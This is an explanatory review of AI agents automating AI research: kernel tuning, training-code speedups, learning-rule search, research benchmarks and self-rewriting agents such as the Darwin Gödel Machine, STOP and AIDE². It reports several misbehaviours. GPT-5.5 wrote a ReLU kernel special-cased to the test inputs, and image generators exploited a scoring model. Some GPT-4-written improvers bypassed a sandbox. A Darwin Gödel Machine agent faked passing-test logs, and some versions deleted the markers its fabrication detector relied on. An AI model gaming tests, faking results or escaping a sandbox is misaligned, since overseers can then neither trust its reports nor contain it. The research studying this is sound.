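Newer models have found subtler shortcuts. One KernelBench task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equalled the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it was the size used in the test. Its reported speedup was 374x. The kernel calculated ReLU correctly for any other size, so testing it with inputs of different sizes would not have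 exposed the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the input sizes the same and multiplied the values by 3, 0.01 or −1. Negative inputs exposed most of the cheating. Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four to be reward hacking. When they removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked for new kernels, those four shortcuts disappeared.

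Hiding the evaluator's code can also make scores more trustworthy. Ai and colleagues let three set-ups read the code that scored their signal-filtering programs, including its fixed test cases. Access to the code raised their scores by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. Two of the three did worse on the new signals than they did without access.

Google's tile-size rule was less exposed to these problems. Google tested the final rule on matrix shapes that the search had not used. AlphaEvolve also could not change the kernel's arithmetic, so no candidate could gain speed by skipping part of the calculation. This restriction also prevented AlphaEvolve from discovering a different way to do the multiplication.

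## Training code and learning algorithms

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training without changing what the model learned. A better learning algorithm would let a model learn more from the same amount of computation. Hardware limits how fast a fixed calculation can run, but nobody knows how far learning algorithms can improve. Many tests of AI systems on training code give a single score for both kinds of change, so a high score could come from either.

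### Anthropic's speed test

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

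Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on the starting code and isn't a measure of speedup in real training. The starting code evidently left room for a gain that large, whereas code that specialists have already tuned, such as Gemini's training kernel, leaves far less. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test also runs on ordinary processors, so it doesn't involve the GPU kernels that take up most of a large training run's time.

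Comparing models is more useful than looking at any one speedup, because every model takes the same test. Mythos Preview's program ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The comparison with people is less precise, since a researcher given a month might speed the program up by well over 4 times. The faster program must still do the same job, so the test can't show whether Claude can improve how a model learns.

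### Loss functions, update rules and settings

A training program repeatedly shows the model a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. It then adjusts every parameter to reduce the loss. The simplest update rule for a parameter *w* is

*w* ← *w* − η*g*,

where the gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If *g* is 2 and η is 0.01, *w* falls by 0.02.

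Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers, are numbers that people choose before training starts. An engineer can make the same training steps run faster, choose better hyperparameters, or change the loss or the update rule. The last option comes closest to inventing a new way to learn.

Computers had already found new update rules and losses before language models could run research projects. Most large language models have learned with Adam or its variant AdamW, which people designed. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In 2023 Google researchers published Lion, which came from an evolutionary search over short programs that started from AdamW. Lion blends the latest gradient with a single running average and uses only the sign of the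 result *c*:

*w* ← *w* − η × sign(*c*).

Lion moves every parameter up or down by the same amount at each step, apart from a separate term that shrinks large parameters. It stores one fewer number per parameter than Adam, which saves 40 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion parameters if each number takes four bytes. The researchers simplified the winning program by hand before publishing it. Google used Lion in its search advertising system, but AdamW remained the usual choice. The most successful recent alternative to AdamW is Muon, which human researchers developed in 2024. Muon treats the update to each parameter matrix as a whole and evens out its strength across different directions.

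DiscoPOP (2024) is a loss function for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. The standard loss for this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is −log σ(βρ), where ρ measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To find DiscoPOP, Sakana AI and its university partners had a language model write new loss functions, trained a model with each, and gave the language model the results. DiscoPOP mixes the DPO loss with a second one, *e*^(−βρ), in proportions that depend on ρ. Hugging Face's training library offers it among many options, but DPO remains more common. Sakana later used its ShinkaEvolve system to find a loss for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of their many sub-networks. This loss helps spread the work evenly among the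 sub-networks.

### Autoresearch

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project that lets a coding agent run training experiments unattended. The agent edits one file, trains a language model for exactly five minutes and keeps the edit if the result improves. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may make any change to the model's design, hyperparameters, update rule or training loop, but may not change the data, the time limit or the code that measures the result.

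The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. A model that gave every byte in the text a probability of one half would score 1. Training time is fixed at five minutes, so a program that runs 20% faster completes 20% more steps. The score therefore reflects both the program's speed and how much the model learns from each step. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents made seven successful changes to this program. Some increased the number of steps, some gave the model more parameters, and others improved what it learned from each step.

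In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the freedom to edit code helps. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's file. Older search methods could adjust only those, while language models either adjusted the same 14 or rewrote the whole file. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs, and the starting score was about 0.991.

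| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole file | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random choice | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
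| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

TPE and CMA-ES use no built-in knowledge of neural networks. TPE estimates where good and bad settings have clustered so far and samples where the good ones are relatively common. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts, stretches or shrinks towards the better results. Both learned to avoid settings that made the program run out of memory. Running out of memory caused 11% of TPE's trials and 16% of CMA-ES's to fail. A method that relied on a language model to predict good settings failed on 48% of trials, not much less often than random choice at 56%, even though the model's input included the earlier failures.

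Editing the whole file therefore achieved about as much as a good hyperparameter search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it. With Opus 4.6, though, the gap to TPE was 0.0002, far smaller than the differences between runs, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better than CMA-ES on average. The study did not classify the edits, so some may have changed the learning rule without helping much. It also covered only one task, and the models could not look up papers or documentation.

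The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES ran the search, and on 30% of trials a language model received its proposal and could override it. In one case CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU, and chose an attention pattern that needed less compute. That trial set a new best score for the run. In two test runs where the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made 80% of the proposals, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

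### The nanoGPT speedrun and Recursive's results

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between about 27 equally likely words or word fragments. The first entry, in 2024, took 45 minutes. By mid-2026 contestants had cut this to 79.7 seconds on the same type of hardware, about 34 times faster. They used faster kernels and changed the model's design and the update rule. The contest also helped to establish the update rule Muon.

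AI agents once struggled even to repeat this progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether they could reproduce 19 successive improvements from the contest, and they recovered less than half of the speedup people had achieved.

The startup Recursive then used AI to beat the latest record. Its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment, according to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). It follows many lines of research at once. AI Engineer (2026) lists the first results:

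| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| nanoGPT speedrun, seconds | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| GPU kernels, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS* describes the speedrun result as beating "a two-year human leaderboard record". The improvement was 2.8%, after 83 human records had left much less room for improvement. Recursive compares the size of this gain with recent human contributions, which seems fair.

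The autoresearch result is more relevant to learning. Recursive's program reached the same loss 1.3 times faster than the previous best, which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had produced. One of its changes gave the model tables of learned values for pairs and triples of neighbouring words or fragments, and added these values to the information that attention combines. The model can then look up a common phrase instead of using computation to recognise it. A search restricted to numerical settings could not have found this change, because it alters the model's design. However, models have used word pairs and triples for decades, and the change does not alter the rule that updates the parameters during training.

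### Counting steps instead of seconds

A second nanoGPT contest, the optimiser speedrun, comes closer to isolating that rule. Its entrants may change only the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the parameters, while entrants in the main contest can change almost anything to save time (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). The optimiser contest counts training steps, so a faster kernel doesn't improve an entrant's result.

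Prime Intellect gave 18 models this task in 153 runs. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access, and started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps. An agent could claim a new record only after training eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.28 by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier tests had, for example, manipulated the number of runs to pass the statistical check.

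Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, 17% fewer than the starting program and 82% of the way to the human record. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, 2,930. These are the best of several runs, and Prime Intellect ran the promising ones for longer. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and had reached 3,010 steps after the first day.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas, such as limiting the size of updates or averaging the parameters near the end of training. None invented a fundamentally new method. The strongest models were better at experimenting. They repeated tests with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after changing the rest of the program. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that worked together. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after a single unlucky run or a bug they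 had introduced.

These results show that AI can improve a learning rule by adapting and combining known techniques. But the contest counts steps regardless of how much computation each one takes, so an update rule that needs fewer steps may still be slower in practice.

### AI4AI-Bench

The speedruns concern one small model that thousands of people have studied. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on ten research repositories, each with its own way of producing a model. Most train a model, but two average or prune existing models without further training. Chi and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm is especially valuable because every later training run inherits it. A faster kernel also carries over to later runs, but the roofline limits how much faster it can get.

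Chi and colleagues give an agent four hours on one GPU to read a repository, edit its code and run experiments. The agent can check its progress as often as it likes with a test that approximates the final one but takes less compute. It then submits only the source code, not any model it has trained. The researchers run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent never sees. They run and score the repository's original code in the same way, so any systematic difference comes from the edits.

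The ten tasks use different units, so Chi and colleagues convert each result into a score. If *b* is the result of the existing algorithm, *x* is the new result and *x** is the best value the measure allows, any improvement scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (*x* − *b*)/(*x** − *b*).

The existing algorithm therefore scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. A worse result scores between 0 and 0.1, and a submission that produces no usable model scores 0. On the preference task, for example, the repository's existing algorithm, DPO, produces a model that follows 42.4% of the test instructions. The best submission raised this to 62.2%, about a third of the way from 42.4% to 100%, so it scored 0.409.

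| Task | Measure | Existing algorithm | Best submission | Perfect result | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Learning to play Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Learning from a larger model | Maths problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 100% | 0.121 |
| Learning to judge answers | Benchmark score | 74.9 | 77.1 | 100 | 0.179 |
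| Learning from preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 0.409 |
| Generating attractive images | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 23.23 | 0.714 |
| Unlearning chosen data | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 0.207 |
| Generating molecules | Loss | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Averaging 72 image models | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 100% | 0.143 |
| Pruning a language model | Perplexity | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 | 0.420 |

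The test covered six AI systems at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks before it acts, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 0.250, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, although many were so close to 0.1 that the difference could easily be chance.

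Two tasks raise the mean a good deal. Without Sokoban and pruning, it falls to 0.124.

The aesthetic score may also be misleading. It comes from a frozen model, and the agents could train their image generator directly against that model. Aesthetic models of this kind are trained on people's ratings from 1 to 10, so a score of 17.7 is far outside the range of their training data. The generator has probably learned to exploit the scoring model (reward hacking) rather than to make pictures that people would like three times as much.

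### The choice of a perfect score

Chi and colleagues set the top of the scale at the best score the measure allows, so they don't have to guess how good an algorithm could be. But on most tasks no algorithm could reach that score. For example, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters is very unlikely to solve every competition programming problem after 12 hours of training, however well it learns.

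For some measures, a perfect score is impossible even in principle. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and the benchmark treats 1 as the optimum. If every next word in a text were equally likely to be either of two words, the best possible model would have a perplexity of 2. If the existing algorithm reached 4, a submission that produced this best possible model would cover only half the distance to 1 on the benchmark's logarithmic scale, and would score 0.55.

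The scale is therefore better suited to comparing submissions with each other and with the existing code. A mean of 0.166 does not show that agents covered only 7% of the distance to the best possible algorithm.

### How often agents change the learning procedure

Chi and colleagues also had a language model read the edits and sort them by what they changed. This analysis excluded Kimi K3's ten attempts, and the language model found no change it could classify in another 17 submissions. Of the remaining 263, 141 kept the same learning procedure and changed only how long the program trained, which hyperparameters it used, which saved version it kept, or how many parameters it trained. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the data or the kind of feedback the model learned from.

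Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without Sokoban, the averages are closer, at 0.182 and 0.128. Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems also changed the learning procedure more often, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the change alone.

A submission can change the learning procedure by switching to an existing one. For example, the repository for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, trains its model by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The submissions with perfect scores instead used a puzzle solver to find the best move in many positions and trained the model to copy those moves. One also let the model play and supplied the correct move in each position it reached, a technique from around 2010 called DAgger. Copying a solver was a good decision here, but it only works where a solver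 already exists, so it offers little to a training run on harder problems.

The existing code for the weight-averaging task gives 72 image models equal weight. In an unusually careful submission, one agent first rewrote the test so that checking a new set of weights took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. This speedup made it practical to search for a better algorithm. The agent compared five methods and found that learning the weights by gradient descent did about as well as adding models one at a time and keeping those that helped.

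### What more reasoning effort changed

The share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Only OpenAI's models had the lowest setting, but their mean score rose by a similar amount, from 0.094 to 0.204.

Chi and colleagues conclude that effort mainly makes agents more willing to attempt the changes that pay off, but their figures allow other explanations. With more effort, OpenAI's models ran 16 evaluations in a typical attempt instead of 4 and edited 246 lines instead of 18, so they had more chances to find and fix mistakes. Across all the systems, 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero came from the two lowest effort settings, so some of the improvement came from submitting a program that worked.

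More effort did not always improve scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.288 at medium effort but 0.225 at maximum effort. The drop came from Sokoban, where Opus 5 solved every puzzle at the three lowest effort settings but fewer than a quarter at the two highest. On the other nine tasks, its average score was highest at maximum effort.

### Published recipes and newer models

Agents can often improve methods that fewer people have tuned. In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce methods from recent AI papers and then try to beat them. The agents succeeded for 105 papers, taking about five hours on each and improving results by nearly 10% on average. Some of the changes were to a model's architecture or algorithm, but the paper reports these as selected cases, so it is unclear how common they were.

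The newest models can also build a whole training program. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a basic program, a collection of web text and 12 hours on four GPUs to design and train a language model. It compared the results with the published human recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, run for the same time on the same hardware. In the November test, Claude Opus 5.5 used about half as much computation as the human recipe and reached a perplexity of 12.77, against the recipe's 14.17 (lower is better).

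Opus 5.5 achieved this by training a smaller model on less text with better settings. It replaced AdamW with Muon, used smaller batches and gradually lowered the learning rate over the last 40% of training, compared with the last 1.3% in the OLMo 2 run. All of these techniques were already known. The original OLMo 2 recipe was written for training on trillions of words, so it was not optimal for a 12-hour run. A recipe tuned for that length by a specialist would have been harder to beat.

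Speed still explained most of the differences between the agents. All of them chose the same broad type of model, and the five with the lowest perplexity were the five that performed the most computation. Their compiled programs ran at 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each GPU, while uncompiled ones ran at 307 to 513. In a fixed time, an agent that couldn't make its program fast had little chance to benefit from a better way of learning.

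### From small models to large ones

These experiments use small models because an agent has to run hundreds of trials, but an improvement may disappear on a large one. Anthropic met this problem when its agents looked for a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in production.

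Learning rules can keep working at a larger scale, as Muon did. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, more than 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Moonshot first had to add a step to limit some of the values in attention. These values had grown large enough to make training unstable, but only in larger models.

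## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. The agents that tuned kernels and training programs edited other people's code, but an agent that can do that can also edit its own harness. Since 2023, several groups have built systems that do this repeatedly. The idea is older than language models, and in its original form the program had to prove that a change would help before making it.

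### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program in which one part works on a task while another searches for rewrites of the program's code and proofs about them. The program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code and the possible behaviour of its surroundings. The axioms also define its utility, which measures expected success over the rest of the program's life. When the search finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the program makes the rewrite. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

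This rule takes later rewrites into account, because the search continues if the code is left unchanged. The utility of leaving it unchanged includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose that one rewrite would gain 5 points now but rule out another, worth 20, that the search would find tomorrow. Waiting is then worth more, so there is no valid proof in favour of the 5-point rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the starting search.

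Some of the proofs could be short. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the program only has to prove that the change will save more time over its lifetime than it takes to make, without calculating its exact utility. But the program must pass up any improvement that it can't prove is worthwhile. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the theorems of Rice and Blum add further limits. The proof search also starts out as a form of Levin's universal search, with the same enormous constant factor.

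Language models add a more practical obstacle. An agent can prove in Lean that a faster function returns the same results as the old one, because both functions have exact definitions. But nobody can write axioms that imply a language model will fix more bugs with a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a test-running tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Later systems therefore try out the changed agent on a set of tasks. This lets them judge changes that nobody can prove useful, but they may accept a bad change that scored well by luck or through a flaw in the test.

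### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes any program and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can take its own source code as input.

It then needs a way to score improvers. STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set *D* of practice tasks:

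*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

Here *s* is the starting program for a task, *u* is the function that scores it, *L* is the language model, and the sum runs over the tasks. In each round, the current improver searches for its own replacement:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

In each practice puzzle, the program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from examples, a few of them mislabelled. A hidden rule set each label according to whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on new puzzles rose over three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but faulty code, which became the improver for the next round.

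Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers, from the fourth round, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the original improver on all five, raising the score from 21.2% to 75.1% on logical formulas but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about placing facilities. GPT-4 had added familiar search methods, such as keeping several good candidates at once or, like STOKE, sometimes accepting a worse program.

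The scoring function was also flawed, and some programs scored an accuracy of more than 1,000% by returning their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 42 of them appeared to bypass the sandbox, a setting that restricts what generated code can do. The reason given in the code comments was usually efficiency. A written warning did not reduce the rate.

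### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this approach to a complete coding agent. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Each round has four steps:

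1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

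After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably because the agent that scored best on the 50 tasks was partly lucky. The successful changes included a tool that shows selected lines instead of a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

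*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results for versions of the system with one part removed or simplified.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The archive of earlier agents made the largest difference. Without it, one harmful change handicaps every later agent, while the full system can return to an older agent. It can also build on an agent that scored lower than its parent, and the best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors.

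When the original agent made every change, 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This is the best evidence that the changes also improved the system's ability to change itself. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because luck can affect such searches a good deal and one run took about two weeks.

The researchers did not let the agents change the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote the agents throughout.

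Some agents also cheated. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing tests without running them. The log entered the agent's context, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code worked. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications, some versions deleted the markers the detector relied on and earned a perfect score. The researchers noticed this because the archive records every change.

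### A good agent may have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. A related system, SICA, relies on it even more heavily, because the best agent so far always makes the next change. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) report in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The score fluctuated along the way, from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14.

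Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score in finished searches with the best score among its descendants. For the measures that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so present scores accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in later success. Noisy scores may partly explain the weak correlations, since on 50 tasks chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about seven percentage points.

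The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the share of attempted tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose every agent attempts 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its three children pass 24, 25 and 26. Agent B passes 27, and its three children pass 33, 34 and 35. The system is more likely to build on B, even though A passed more tests itself, because B's clade has passed 54% of its tests and A's has passed 44%.

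The clade measure's correlation with the later success of descendants was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the test results most closely tied to the outcome they were predicting. The measure doesn't work for a new agent, which has no descendants, so the system can evaluate it only by its own score.

In a direct comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and SICA's 30. Differences of two tasks are too small to show which method finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine did use clearly less computation, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Part of that saving came from better scheduling, which lets it test older agents while it creates new ones.

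The name refers to a theorem that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the true long-term value of every clade. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent matters. The real system can only roughly estimate each clade's value.

### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the step that turns test logs into instructions for the next change. That step suits coding, because an agent that gets better at coding may well get better at editing agents. Getting better at judging research papers doesn't help an agent edit code in the same way.

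In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into a single editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own instructions and tools. On paper review (predicting whether a conference accepted a paper), the system's test score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing human-designed agent. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers adapted to the task by hand scored 0.590, but the difference from 0.710 was not statistically significant.

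The researchers then tested whether the improvement procedure itself had become better. They took meta agents from the runs on paper review and robot control, froze their code, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent that graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a subject new to the meta agents.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
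| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs it had acquired code that tracked scores across generations and a store of notes about what had worked. According to one note, the latest agent accepted 94% of papers because of an over-correction in the previous round.

The advantage was mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.640 and the original one 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

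Organon, a system from Huawei, revises itself during a task (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Organon*). After each batch of attempts, the agent can change how it chooses programs to build on, how it instructs its helpers or how it diagnoses failures, and it can undo a change that doesn't work. It can't alter the official score or the number of attempts. Organon beat the other search systems on all ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests. Its average score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which adapts only certain parts of its search. The other systems differ from Organon in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the revisions contributed.

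### AIDE²: the two loops

Weco AI introduced AIDE² in September 2026. It measures agents on AI research tasks, so it does not rely on coding skill carrying over to research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget for the language model and experiments. The agent edits the program repeatedly, sees a public score for its attempts, and finally submits one version. AIDE² then scores this version on data the agent has never seen. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent attempts each task several times, and its grade is its average hidden score over all the tasks.

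In the outer loop, a second research agent reads earlier agents' code and grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one. The rewritten agent attempts the same tasks with the same budgets and replaces the best agent only if its grade is higher.

The hidden scores filter out agents that improve only the scores they can see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public scores. The fixed budget prevents an agent from earning a better grade by spending more. For example, several proposals made the agent combine the answers of many model calls, but AIDE² kept none of them because the extra calls used money that could have paid for more experiments.

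The starting agent was a simplified version of an older Weco product. The researchers compared the results with those of Weco's current research agent, which people had developed over two years. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

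The final grade probably includes some luck, because grades vary from run to run and an agent that wins a comparison by chance keeps its place until another beats it. Several rejected proposals fell short by 0.004 to 0.007, which is within that variation.

### What AIDE² changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The agent from step 85 maintained five kinds of strategy, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. It shifted effort towards those that did well, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on the best program so far.

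Agent 85 also sends the language model a short summary of earlier attempts, whereas the starting agent sent the full record at almost every step. By the end of a run, agent 85's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

Other changes contributed less. Agent 85 has a rule for avoiding programs whose high scores might be flukes, but when the researchers replayed it on the test runs, it never changed which program the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

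### Results on other benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to select them. ALE-Bench uses programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning contests, and FML-Bench uses realistic research code. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving a physics-based weather model, is unlike anything AIDE² had used for selection. Higher numbers are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

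| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Agent 85 beat the starting agent on all four tests, so luck and overfitting to the selection tasks do not fully explain the improvement. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the simplified one. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the gap between them on MLE-Bench is about the size of the measurement error. The impressive-looking weather result comes from only one task, with three runs per agent.

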